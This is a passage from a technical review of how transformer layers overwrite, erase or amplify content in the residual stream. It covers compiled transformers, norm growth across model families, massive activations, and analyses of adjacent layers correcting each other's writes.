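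The deletions also keep the norm bounded, however many passes the model runs. After each MLP, the stream contains four one-hot vectors (`parity`, `done`, the position and the neighbour's position), so its norm is 2. Attention adds two more vectors, raising the norm to 2.45, and the MLP then removes them, returning it to 2.

Like Tracr, ALTA omits layer normalization, so the main source of error is attention that isn't fully concentrated on one position. A clearing rule compensates for this error. It has only one condition, so its hidden unit outputs the stored value, and if attention wrote 0.99 instead of 1, the unit subtracts 0.99. The rules that update `parity` have four conditions, and with them the same error would leave 0.01 of the old value behind. Shaw and colleagues keep such errors tiny by multiplying attention scores by a large factor, 100 by default.

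### Replacing values without subtraction

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) use a different method of overwriting in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. Their compiler translates production systems, which are lists of condition-action rules, into a modified transformer that has attention but no MLPs or standard layer normalization. Each variable has a fixed block of the stream, called a register, that stores its value as a one-hot vector.

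To change a register's value, attention adds the new value at double strength. Suppose a register has three possible values and currently contains the first, (1, 0, 0). Writing the third gives (1, 0, 2). A normalization step then sets the register's largest entry to 1 and the others to 0, which leaves (0, 0, 1). This removes the old value without any component having to read it or write its negative. Registers that received no new value stay the same.

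Pre-norm and post-norm transformers cannot overwrite this way, because their normalization cannot remove only the smaller entries of a register from the stream. This construction therefore shows what a model could do with a different normalization step, rather than how an ordinary transformer might free memory.

In the modified architecture, a fixed set of registers is enough for arbitrarily long computations. Smolensky and colleagues prove this by simulating a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each position in the transformer represents one cell of the tape and has registers for the cell's symbol, the machine's state, and a mark showing whether the machine is currently at that cell. Five layers carry out one instruction, and the model repeats its layers, rewriting the same registers each time, until no rule applies.

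### A computer inside a looped transformer

General-purpose computers built from looped transformers also rewrite their memory at every step. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) builds on a 2023 construction by Giannou and colleagues, which used ten layers to execute a single type of instruction. *Loom* supports 22 types with eight layers, executing one instruction per pass, and can run programs written in a subset of C. The default version has a fixed state of 1,024 positions with 155 dimensions each, so it has to clear old contents as it runs.

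The subtraction layer is a clear example of freed memory, because it stores a result in dimensions that previously held an input. An earlier layer loads two numbers from memory into registers at one position. The subtraction layer erases both and writes their difference into the first number's register, and the next layer copies the difference to memory. For 8-bit numbers, the subtraction layer has 80 hidden units, 32 of which only clear the registers.

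Loom also reuses the space that holds an address. Its STORE instruction saves a number at a location the program computes at runtime. The register for the write address initially holds an address from the instruction itself. An MLP detects and subtracts each bit of that address, then writes the bits of the computed one.

Each pass starts from the state the last one left, so small errors would accumulate without correction. Loom stores every bit as 1 or −1, and its eighth layer moves any value within 0.1 of either number back to it. The model passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, some of which ran for up to 1,000 instructions. Loom also omits layer normalization, so it does not have to estimate the stream's scale.

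### Keeping values for less time

A compiler can also save space by keeping each value in the stream for less time. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, compile a small trained story generator into 40 layers that they add to a larger language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the compiler they started from, each generator neuron's output takes up one entry of the stream until the next layer reads it. They changed the compiler so that each neuron adds directly to the sums that the next layer uses, and its own output never enters the stream. The model also builds the vectors for memory lookups only just before using them.

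Together, these changes reduced the width from 6,912 to 5,632. This saving of 1,280 entries is smaller than the 6,400 neuron outputs that no longer needed one, presumably because the new sums also take up space and the old compiler did not have to store all 6,400 outputs at once. The circuit's last added layer keeps only a code for the next character. Unlike the other compiled models, the larger model uses normalization, but in the tested runs the circuit still produced exactly the same characters as a separate integer version of the generator.

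Erasure is unnecessary if a model can store its memory in the text it generates. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, simulate a computer whose memory can be read and written at any address. Each time the program writes to memory, the transformer outputs the address and the new value as tokens. It reads an address by attending to the most recent entry for it, so older values stay in the text but are not used. But the text grows with every step of the program, whereas Loom's state stays the same size.

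### What the constructions imply about trained models

These models show that a transformer can erase values, overwrite them and reuse their space even though it only adds to its stream. If trained models do not free memory, the additive update alone can't be the reason. The constructions also show that storing many variables does not by itself require exponential norm growth. The norm grows only as a square root when Friedman and colleagues give every output a new address, and it stays bounded in ALTA's parity program. Neither design has the pressure towards larger writes that normalization creates.

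A compiled or hand-built transformer cannot show how often training finds the same solution. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream so that researchers know exactly what the model stores, while Loom has to erase values because it runs in a loop with a fixed amount of memory. An ordinary language model has different weights at each layer and may have enough room to leave old values in place.

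Shaw and colleagues studied the gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. They found cases where training on inputs and outputs alone failed to produce an algorithm that ALTA can compile. Training on every intermediate state of the program was enough in some of these cases, but not all.

The ALTA paper also proves that its compiled MLP weights can be a stable solution when a model is trained on the correct state after each MLP. The loss measures how far each MLP's output is from that state and adds a small penalty for large weights. If every rule and condition matters for the training data, a slight change to any single weight increases the loss. The proof covers the −1 weights that overwrite variables such as `parity`, but not the rules that clear attention outputs. In this training, the correct states also specify which old values should be gone. Language models are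 trained to predict the next token instead, so deleting a value reduces their loss only if it improves a prediction.

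## Measurements of residual-stream norm by layer, and where the growth comes from

In 2023, two interpretability researchers independently noticed that residual-stream norms grow exponentially with depth, one in GPT-2 small and the other in GPT-2 XL. They then compared several model families and searched the weights of GPT-2 XL for the cause. The factor of about 1.045 per layer comes from their work.

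### Norm curves in GPT-2 and other early models

The researchers had GPT-4 write dozens of short texts that resembled GPT-2's training data, and added a few of their own. They ran these through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and recorded the norm of the residual stream after each layer, leaving out the first position, which behaves differently. At the other positions, the norm rose from about 30 to more than 200. It grew quickly in the first few layers, then at a steady rate that averaged about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, multiplying the norm by about 4.9.

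Most of the other models they measured, including Meta's OPT family, also had long stretches that look straight on a logarithmic plot. The smallest models, GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, grew faster than exponentially, meaning that the growth factor rose with depth. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the stream's entries, which is proportional to its norm, grew from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the twelfth, an average increase of 21% per layer.

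In some models from EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that trained GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm fell in the later layers. The researchers had expected normalization to make old content too difficult to cancel. They suggested that a model might learn to predict the normalization scale well enough to delete part of the stream. The norm can fall only if layers write vectors that oppose the stream, so these curves are evidence that some trained models partly erase old content. They do not show what the layers erase or whether later layers reuse the space.

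### Newer models, and how far "exponential" holds

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports per-layer growth factors of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the layers it analyses, the norm grew by total factors of 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4 respectively. Constant growth at the per-layer rates would not produce these totals. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, but would need about 14 to grow 4.3-fold at 1.111 per layer. At 1.326 per layer, Qwen3-8B-Base would grow 4.4-fold in fewer than six of its 36 layers. If the total covers most of that model, the average rate is closer to 4% per layer, and the growth must be concentrated in a few places.

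The residual-stream norm of Llama 3.1 8B also grows unevenly. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured the stream at the last token of 1,000 text samples. The size of the change from one sublayer to the next was roughly constant in the early layers and increased most steeply in the final third. This profile could still fit exponential growth, which also looks nearly flat at first and steep at the end on a linear scale. However, successive stream vectors also became more similar in direction with depth. This rules out the simplest account of exponential growth, in which every layer adds an orthogonal write of the same relative size and so turns the stream by the same angle.

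Liu and colleagues state that the mean norm in Llama-3.2-1B grows much more, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. But that model has only 16 layers, so the numbers may belong to Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper also studies and which has 32. The graph that the paper cites for the exponential trend is also captioned as the mean distance of harmful prompts from their center, not the norm. The hundredfold increase therefore cannot be used as a measurement of Llama-3.2-1B.

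Exponential growth is easier to distinguish from linear growth when a model's norm grows more. For a 4.9-fold increase, an exponential curve is 25% below a straight line with the same endpoints at the halfway point, a gap that is easy to see in GPT-2 XL. For the 1.5-fold increase in Gemma-2-2B, the gap is only 2%, and the norms that Guda measured varied by 2% to 4% between prompts, so linear and exponential growth would be hard to tell apart in that model.

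Norm growth is thus roughly exponential in the middle of GPT-2 XL and over long stretches of several other early models, but not across whole models in general, and there is no common rate. At ordinary tokens, the usable measurements here show less than tenfold growth, although *LayerRoPE* describes norms that often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the last layer. Increases of a hundredfold or more do occur at the first token.

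### Two explanations for the growth

In GPT-2 XL, both attention and MLP outputs grew roughly in step with the residual stream, though attention outputs did so only until about layer 30. The researchers first thought that each layer might return a transformed copy of what it reads, which would make its output about as large as the stream. But layers read normalized inputs, so something else must make later outputs larger.

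They considered two possible explanations for the growth. Later layers might have larger weights, so that the same input produces a larger output. Or the direction of the stream might contain information, such as the number of features present, that survives normalization and makes later outputs larger.

A small example shows how the number of features could have this effect. The vectors (−½, ½, −½, ½) and (−½, ½, ½, ½) both have length 1. Suppose one neuron detects an alternating pattern with input weights (−1, 1, −1, 1), and another detects a difference between the first and third entries with input weights (−1, 0, 1, 0). The first vector gives these neurons inputs of 2 and 0, and the second gives them 1 and 1. If each neuron outputs 1 whenever its input is above 0.5, the first vector activates one neuron and the second activates both. If the two neurons write equally long vectors at right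 angles to each other, their combined output is √2 times as long for the second vector as for the first, although the two vectors have the same length. If the number of features rose with depth, outputs could therefore grow without larger weights.

### Testing the weights of GPT-2 XL

To separate the explanations, the researchers tested whether the weights alone would produce the growth. For attention, they computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of each head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head writes for a given input. This norm is roughly the length of the head's output for a typical random normalized input. The norms grew with depth at about the same rate as the actual attention output, which supports the explanation based on weights.

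However, only the rate matches. When the researchers fed random inputs to all 25 heads in a layer and added up the results, the total was about five times as long as the real attention output. One would expect a factor of five from adding 25 unrelated vectors of equal length, since √25 = 5. Real heads do not behave like this, possibly because they attend heavily to the first token, where they may read out very little.

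The MLP test also used random vectors, because if later MLPs produce larger outputs even for inputs unrelated to depth, the cause must be in their weights. The outputs grew at the expected 4.5% per layer, but only from layer 30 to layer 43, and they were much larger than the MLPs' outputs on real stream vectors. Random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real ones do, so they don't represent the MLPs' normal inputs well.

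No single MLP weight matrix grew at the expected rate, but the share of neurons with positive input rose exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20. This share also rose for random inputs, so the increase also comes from the weights, although it is not visible in their norms. The evidence favours the explanation that training gave the layers weights that produce larger outputs, with different causes at different depths. The number of features could also contribute, because the random inputs gave the wrong scale throughout.

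### Overshadowing old information

The researchers favored the explanation that norm growth helps the model forget old features. Normalization makes an old feature hard to cancel exactly, but a later layer can easily overshadow it by writing new features 4.5% larger. The newest features then dominate, and a component can amplify the few old ones that later layers still need. This is a hypothesis about why training produces growth, whereas the weight tests examine how the growth happens. The researchers did not test whether models that forget in this way predict text better.

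One of their own measurements weakens the hypothesis. If each sublayer's output were uncorrelated with the stream, outputs of the observed size would produce far less growth than they measured, so the real outputs must partly point in the same direction as the stream. That part strengthens what is already there, and only the remainder can overshadow it. The stream in Llama 3.1 8B behaves similarly. Fernando and Guitchounts found that its individual entries tend to keep their sign as they grow, and concluded that the model amplifies certain directions in later layers.

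In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found further evidence that different layers make similar changes. They compared the streams at different layers of 16 newer models, from the Pythia, OLMo-2, Qwen3.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, over 10,000 passages of text per model. The layers' states were more alike than they would be if the writes were independent, largely because the writes were correlated. But the similarity measure ignores rotations, so two layers can count as correlated even if one writes at right angles to the other. The result is therefore compatible with amplification but does not demonstrate it.

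The premise that cancelling is hard also depends on how unpredictable the stream's norm is. Guda found that the relative variation in norm between prompts was smaller in wider models, falling roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. If ordinary text behaves similarly, the difficulty of cancelling cannot fully explain norm growth in large models.

### The weight-decay puzzle

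OPT's norms grew even though Meta trained it with a weight decay of 0.1, which should discourage larger weights in later layers. EleutherAI used 0.1 for GPT-Neo and 0.01 for Pythia, while the value for GPT-2 is unknown. If a model has larger weights in every late layer despite this penalty, the larger outputs presumably improve its predictions enough to offset it.

Part of the answer may be that the penalty often does not apply to the learned scale, or gain, of the normalization layers. A layer can then enlarge its output by raising its gains, without enlarging any weight that the penalty covers. The 2023 analysis could not detect this because the researchers merged the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before measuring those matrices. Some of the apparent growth in attention weights may therefore have been growth in the gains.

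*LayerRoPE* examines the gains directly in 16 trained models. In Llama 2 7B, the gains before the MLPs increase almost steadily with depth, and about 99% of the dimensions follow the same curve, so the gains act much like a single multiplier per layer. Most of the other models show a similar trend. The MLP in a Llama model multiplies two linear functions of its input, so doubling the gain can make its output up to four times as large. The trend is clearest in the gains that directly set the size of a write. Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B have such gains in a second normalization layer on each sublayer's output, and those after the MLPs also grow almost steadily with depth.

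Gains can't account for all the growth. The gains before the attention sublayers show no clear trend, and neither do the MLP gains in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B. *LayerRoPE* interprets the pattern as a code that gives each layer its depth, and argues that norm growth is useful rather than a defect. A simpler explanation may be that later layers need larger gains to make their updates large enough relative to a stream whose norm is already large. Trained weights alone can't show whether the larger gains or the larger norm came first.

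### The first token

In GPT-2 XL, the norm at the first position rises steeply in the early layers, levels off far above the norms of all other tokens, and starts to fall after about layer 35. Positions filled with padding tokens follow the same curve. The researchers think the norm can fall because the stream at these positions is the same for every text, so a layer can learn exactly what to subtract.

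The first token's norm can be much larger than those of other tokens. Gahtan and colleagues report that it peaks at 310×, apparently relative to other positions, at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 3 12B the peak is only 11×, at layer 7. In a text of 100 tokens, a 310× peak would make the mean norm about four times the typical one, and the rise and fall of the average would mostly reflect a single token. Norm curves are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the first position was handled.

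Most of this extra length comes from a few entries. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the paper reports two such entries at the first token and often two more at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These entries appeared after layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token.

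Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested what these values do. Setting the four entries to zero at layer 2 destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values over 100 texts changed almost nothing. The model depends on these values but hardly uses their variation from text to text, so they work like fixed constants.

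Massive activations appear in a single layer in the Llama 2 models, but *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that they build up gradually over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies the MLP as their main source and reports that the normalization before the MLP regulates their size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes their growth during training to weight decay, even though weight decay should discourage large writes.

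### How late layers cancel massive activations

Late layers delete the massive values, which are easy to delete because they are constant and in known places. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values through each sublayer of several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write them. The sublayers in between add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same entries. Near the end, one or more sublayers write values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the stream to its normal range.

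| Model | Number of layers | Sublayers that write the massive values | Sublayers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP 2 | MLP 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP 4 | MLP 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs 4 and 5 | MLP 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP 5 | MLPs 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP 7 | MLPs 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP 7 | attention 40 |

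In Llama 2 7B, the MLP that writes the values and the MLP that cancels them work in much the same way. Each has unusually large weights that respond to one direction in the normalized stream. When a token's stream points in that direction, the MLP adds large values to the same few entries, and its output grows with the square of the alignment. Only these two MLPs have such weights, so the model has dedicated components for creating and removing the values.

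This is strong evidence that trained transformers can learn to cancel a large write almost completely. The matching size and sign suggest that the late write depends on the early one, as strict erasure requires, but do not prove it. When a massive value dominates the stream, normalization maps 2,400 and 2,700 to almost the same value, so the cancelling layer can hardly adjust to the difference. In Llama 2 7B the largest value varies by about 5% between texts, so a fixed subtraction would typically leave around 140. Several models use more than one sublayer to cancel the values, and the later ones may remove some of what the earlier ones leave.

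The cancellation happens too late to free much memory. In Llama 2 7B, only one full layer remains afterwards. In the other models in the table, at most the final MLP could still store something in the cleared entries, and Llama 3 8B cancels its massive values in that final MLP. The cancellation more plausibly protects the prediction, because the final normalization would otherwise shrink everything else in the stream to almost nothing. That would be harmful at a full stop or a line break, where the next word depends on the text before it.

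Late cancellation of these values is common in the released Llama and Qwen models, but not every pre-norm model shows it. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports a standard pre-norm baseline in which massive activations emerge after the seventh layer, persist, and keep rising just before the output.

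## Measurements of whether layers write against earlier content

Late layers of Llama and Qwen models cancel massive activations, but these are a few nearly constant values at a few tokens. To find out whether layers also write against ordinary content, researchers have measured the cosine between each layer's write and earlier content in the stream, across many tokens. A negative cosine means that part of the write points against that content. Whether this is erasure depends on which vectors are compared and on whether the write would change if the earlier content did.

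### Three different cosines

Csordás and colleagues measure the cosine between each layer's write and the whole stream it is added to. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compare each layer's write with the previous layer's write instead. Other papers compare the stream before a layer with the stream after it. These three cosines have similar names but can have opposite signs.

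Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and one layer writes (0, 1), which makes it (10, 1). The table shows two possible writes by the next layer:

| Next layer's write | Cosine with the previous layer's write | Cosine with the stream | Cosine between the stream before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, −0.2) | −0.2 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.52 | above 0.99 |

The write (0.98, −0.2) removes a fifth of what the previous layer wrote and strengthens the older content. The write (−0.6, 0.8) removes 6% of the older content and strengthens what the previous layer wrote.

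The cosine between successive streams hardly distinguishes these cases. It can be negative only if a write is longer than the stream and points largely against it. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports values above 95% in some late layers and classifies those layers as idle. But a write at right angles to the stream and 30% as long would also give 0.96, even though it turns the stream by 17 degrees. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found very high values between all neighboring layers, often close to 1, and considered the layers' writes more informative. Gahtan and colleagues also report separate similarity measures for the accumulated stream and the layer updates.

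### Writes compared with the whole stream

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They measured each layer's relative contribution, the norm of its write divided by the norm of the stream. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model and fell sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

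The cosine between the write and the stream changed at the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive around the middle. The researchers concluded that much of the first half tends to erase what is in the stream, while the second half strengthens it.

The norm can still grow in the first half. For illustration, if a layer there writes a vector 30% as long as the stream, with a cosine of −0.1 to it, the norm grows by 1.5%. If a layer in the second half writes a vector only 10% as long, with a cosine of 0.3, the norm grows by 3.4%. A smaller write can therefore lengthen the stream more than a larger one if it points more along the stream. The smaller write in this example would also turn the stream less, which fits the increasingly similar streams in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

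Csordás and colleagues give two limits of their cosine measurement, superposition and hidden new features, and both apply here. The part of a write that the cosine hides can be large. At a cosine of −0.2, 4% of the write's squared length lies along the stream, and the other 96% is at right angles to it.

The streams of different tokens also share a large common component. If a layer adds the same vector to every token, and it points against this component, the cosine is negative at every token. But the differences between tokens, which carry the information about the text, stay the same. Subtracting the average stream before computing the cosine would distinguish this case from the erasure of text-specific content.

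The change of sign appeared in every Llama and Qwen model tested. The drop in relative contribution was less consistent across models. Later layers contributed more steadily in the Qwen 3 models than in Llama, and in Qwen 3 32B the later layers contributed more than the early layers.

### What changes when a layer is skipped

Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time, passing the stream unchanged to the next layer, and measured how much each later layer's write changed. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts to include dependences that matter only occasionally.

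Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later layers' writes much more than skipping one in the second half, though the second-half layers were about as important for the model's predictions. Skipping a layer only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens for most layers in the second half. The logit lens converts the stream at an intermediate layer directly into a prediction. These predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the cosine changes sign.

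Together, these results suggest that second-half layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token, which is a plausible interpretation of the positive cosines. They are less informative about the negative ones. Erasure requires a later layer to depend on an earlier write, and first-half layers do depend on each other. However, the measure records only the size of a change, so a layer that cancels an earlier write could get the same score as one that builds on it.

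If layers in the second half work largely independently, the stream must hold everything they need at the same time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the stream's width might therefore be an important bottleneck. If so, clearing stale values in the first half would be useful, but neither experiment tests whether the negative writes do this.

### A follow-up on relational reasoning

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, repeated both measurements on short family stories. In each story, the model has to combine a chain of two to ten relations to name how two people are related. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

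In most of the follow-up's models, later layers again made smaller relative contributions, and their writes pointed increasingly along the stream. Phi-1 was the main exception, as its cosine trend was apparently reversed. In the middle layers, writes were nearly orthogonal to the stream. The plots omit the first quarter of the layers, where contributions are large enough to hide smaller differences. The follow-up therefore supports the claim that late layers strengthen the stream, but adds little evidence that early layers erase it.

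Story length had small and inconsistent effects on the cosine in the pretrained models. After fine-tuning on the task, GPT-2 and Pythia models had markedly lower cosines on longer stories, which Curth and colleagues interpret as a sign of more novel computation. But a fall in the cosine from 0.3 to 0.1, for instance, could mean that a layer adds more new content or erases more of the old.

The follow-up also qualifies the original study's conclusion that models do not use more depth for harder problems. Logit lens readouts showed some larger models reaching plausible answers several layers earlier on easier stories. In activation patching experiments, most models began moving information between tokens earlier when the chain was longer.

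In almost all the models, the probability of family words peaked before the last layers and then fell. Curth and colleagues suggest that these last layers may improve calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy. Late layers can therefore lower the probability of particular words even if most late writes point in the stream's direction.

### Writes compared with the previous layer's write

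Patrawala and colleagues computed the cosine between the writes of every pair of layers and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In most models, adjacent layers wrote against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Individual pairs typically averaged between −0.3 and −0.15, and the lowest reached −0.4. The researchers call this partial reversal of one layer by the next the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism (TLCM), and found it strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. Writes from layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or positively correlated.

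Five of the seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) show the pattern, but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not. The researchers suggest that dropout could be the reason, since both architectures include it after each sublayer. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training, which could make it risky for a layer to subtract the previous layer's expected output. No experiment tests this explanation.

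GPT-2's absence from the list shows that residual-stream norms can grow roughly exponentially without this kind of correction. But averages over whole layers can hide what individual heads do, and GPT-2 Small has an attention head that suppresses tokens that earlier components predicted.

Patrawala and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on image models, which they say found positive cosines between layer contributions. However, *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) measures cosines between the features at different layers rather than between the layers' writes. Features at two depths are usually similar because the later stream still contains most of the earlier one, so the positive values in image models are compatible with negative cosines between adjacent writes.

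Opposition between adjacent layers develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was not consistent 5% of the way through training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, then strengthened and spread to other layers. Two OLMo 2 models showed the same progression. The researchers compared these checkpoints on a single text of about 500 tokens, though they found that longer texts changed the results little.

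Normalizing sublayer inputs cannot by itself explain why adjacent layers oppose each other. It might contribute because it hides the stream's norm from sublayers, which might then write too much to ensure an effect, with the next layer correcting the excess. But Gemma 2 also normalizes each sublayer's output, which should make the stream's norm easier to predict, and its adjacent layers oppose each other more strongly than Gemma 1's. OLMo 2 doesn't normalize sublayer inputs, and its adjacent layers still oppose each other.

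### How much a cosine of −0.2 removes

Suppose one layer writes a = (1, 0), and the next writes b = (−0.2, 0.98), which has the same length. Their cosine is −0.2 and their sum is (0.8, 0.98). The projection ratio of the sum onto a is 0.8, so the second write has removed 20% of a. Most of b is at right angles to a and could contain anything, including new features.

A cosine of −0.2 means that the next layer's write, b, removes a fifth of a only if the two are equally long. With the same cosine, b would remove 40% of a if it were twice as long and 10% if it were half as long. With equal lengths, the remaining 80% of a would mostly survive later layers, because non-adjacent writes do not oppose each other on average. By contrast, in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied, later components erased about 91% of one head's output.

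An average can also hide complete erasure of some features. Suppose a consists of ten orthogonal features of equal size, and b is as long as a. The following changes all give a cosine of −0.2:

- b weakens every feature by 20%.
- b deletes two features and leaves the other eight unchanged.
- b deletes four features, strengthens four others by half, and leaves two unchanged.

Corrections of this size reduce the stream's norm modestly. For 32 writes of length 1, with a cosine of −0.2 between neighbors and 0 between all other pairs, the norm is 4.4, compared with 5.7 for independent writes. The norm still grows with the square root of the number of layers.

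Corrections of the previous write have little effect on the cosine between the next write and the whole stream. If the previous write is 30% as long as the stream, and the next write opposes only that part of the stream, the next write's cosine with the stream is −0.06. The negative cosines that Csordás and colleagues found could come partly from such corrections, but strongly negative cosines would require layers to write against older content too.

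### Which sublayers and tokens are involved

MLPs do most of the correcting. Patrawala and colleagues found that each MLP tends to write against both the attention sublayer just before it and the previous MLP. Attention also writes against earlier MLPs, but the outputs of different attention sublayers are positively correlated. Attention has to supply any new context a correction depends on before an MLP can make that correction.

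The distribution of cosines between adjacent writes for individual tokens has two peaks, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip around −0.1. The researchers used this dip as a threshold and counted any cosine below −0.1 as a correction. They did this for 79,000 tokens of text from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of adjacent layers.

Newlines averaged 12.4 corrections and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation generally had higher counts than ordinary English words. The researchers suggest that the meaning of high-count tokens depends more on context. To support this, they report about one more correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

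Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Among the highest-scoring tokens, "Jul" and "Today" each appeared 100 times with a standard error of zero, probably because all 100 texts begin with the same dated header. If so, these counts come from one context repeated 100 times. The start-of-text marker had no corrections in Llama. The researchers attribute this to its lack of context, but massive activations dominate the stream there, so a change in the previous layer's write would barely alter the input to later layers.

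### Testing whether the next layer responds

The writes of two layers can have a negative cosine without one depending on the other. For example, each layer might add its own fixed vector to every token, with the two vectors pointing in opposite directions.

An experiment in the paper's appendix makes this explanation unlikely. Patrawala and colleagues compared one layer's write at one token with the next layer's write at a different token. If fixed vectors caused the opposition, the cosines between these writes would also be about −0.2. Instead, they averaged −0.004 over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B where the pattern is strongest, with a standard deviation of 0.033. A cosine of −0.2 is about six standard deviations from this average, so the opposition is specific to the token.

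Both layers could still be responding to something else at the same token. For example, one layer might add a feature whenever the token is a number, and the next might subtract that feature from every number token, whether or not the first layer had added it. To test for direct dependence, the researchers scaled the previous layer's write from 0 to 2 times its normal size and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The cosine between the two writes became more negative, almost linearly, as the first write grew. This is good evidence that the next layer opposes the earlier write in response to it, as erasure requires.

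When the write was removed entirely, the cosine between the next layer's write and the missing vector became positive in some cases, mostly in early layers, so the next layer partly supplied what was missing. If the layer simply subtracted a fifth of whatever it found, the cosine would be about zero. The researchers note that the positive cosine may be a separate self-repair effect, since a model never loses a whole write in normal use. It would also fit overwriting rather than freed memory, with the layer pushing some features towards an expected value by reducing them if they are too strong and adding to them if they are too weak.

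### Which directions the next layer opposes

Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's Jacobian to find out whether that layer weakens the whole write or only parts of it. The Jacobian is a matrix J such that if the layer's input changes by a small vector Δ, the layer's own write changes by about JΔ. The stream after the layer therefore changes by about Δ + JΔ.

The researchers split J into directions using the eigenvectors of its symmetrized version, (J + Jᵀ)/2. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue λ that gives the layer's response along that direction:

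- If λ = −1, the layer subtracts as much as was added, so no change remains in that direction.
- If λ = 0, the layer does not respond along that direction.
- If λ = 0.5, the layer adds half as much again.

For each of 50 pairs of writes that oppose each other, Patrawala and colleagues chose the 50 eigenvectors most strongly present in the earlier write. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, compared with around 0 in 50 pairs without opposition. The next layer thus fully cancels small changes in some directions and amplifies them in others, which rules out uniform weakening. When they first presented the study in 2025, the researchers described the cancelled subspace as small, but in the 2026 version they describe the amplified subspace as the smaller of the two.

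An eigenvalue of −1 is closer to erasure than a negative cosine is, because it means that the direction no longer varies with what the earlier layer wrote. However, the symmetrized matrix leaves out part of the response. In two dimensions, suppose that

J = [−1 −1; 1 −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The symmetrized version has −1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so both of its eigenvalues are −1 and the layer appears to cancel every change. But if the input changes by (1, 0), the layer's write changes by (−1, 1), and the stream after the layer changes by (0, 1). The information has moved to the other coordinate, where later layers can still read it.

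The paper's proof is still correct, because it concerns only whether the response points with or against a change, and symmetrizing the Jacobian preserves that. The proof does not show that the information is gone. Showing that would require applying the full Jacobian to the earlier write, or testing whether later layers can still recover the old value.

Together, the chosen eigenvectors account for only a little over 15% of the write's squared length, so the eigenvalues near −1 don't mean that the next layer cancels most of the write. The Jacobian is also accurate only for small changes, with an error of about 5% when the earlier write changes by less than a tenth.

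About 3,000 of the matrix's 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. The next layer therefore opposes small changes in most directions, although perhaps only weakly in many of them. This makes it less likely that the layer responds specifically to the previous layer's write. Patrawala and colleagues point out that the layer receives only the sum of all earlier writes, which makes it unclear how it could isolate the latest one. Repeating the scaling experiment with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the response is specific to what the previous layer wrote.

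### Why correct a write immediately?

Deleting values to free space does not explain why corrections should be concentrated in the layer immediately after a value appears. Patrawala and colleagues note that waiting would let several layers use the value first. Immediate deletion leaves only one layer to read it, although that layer's attention heads can pass it to every later token before the MLP removes it. A value needed only for that step could reasonably be deleted this soon.

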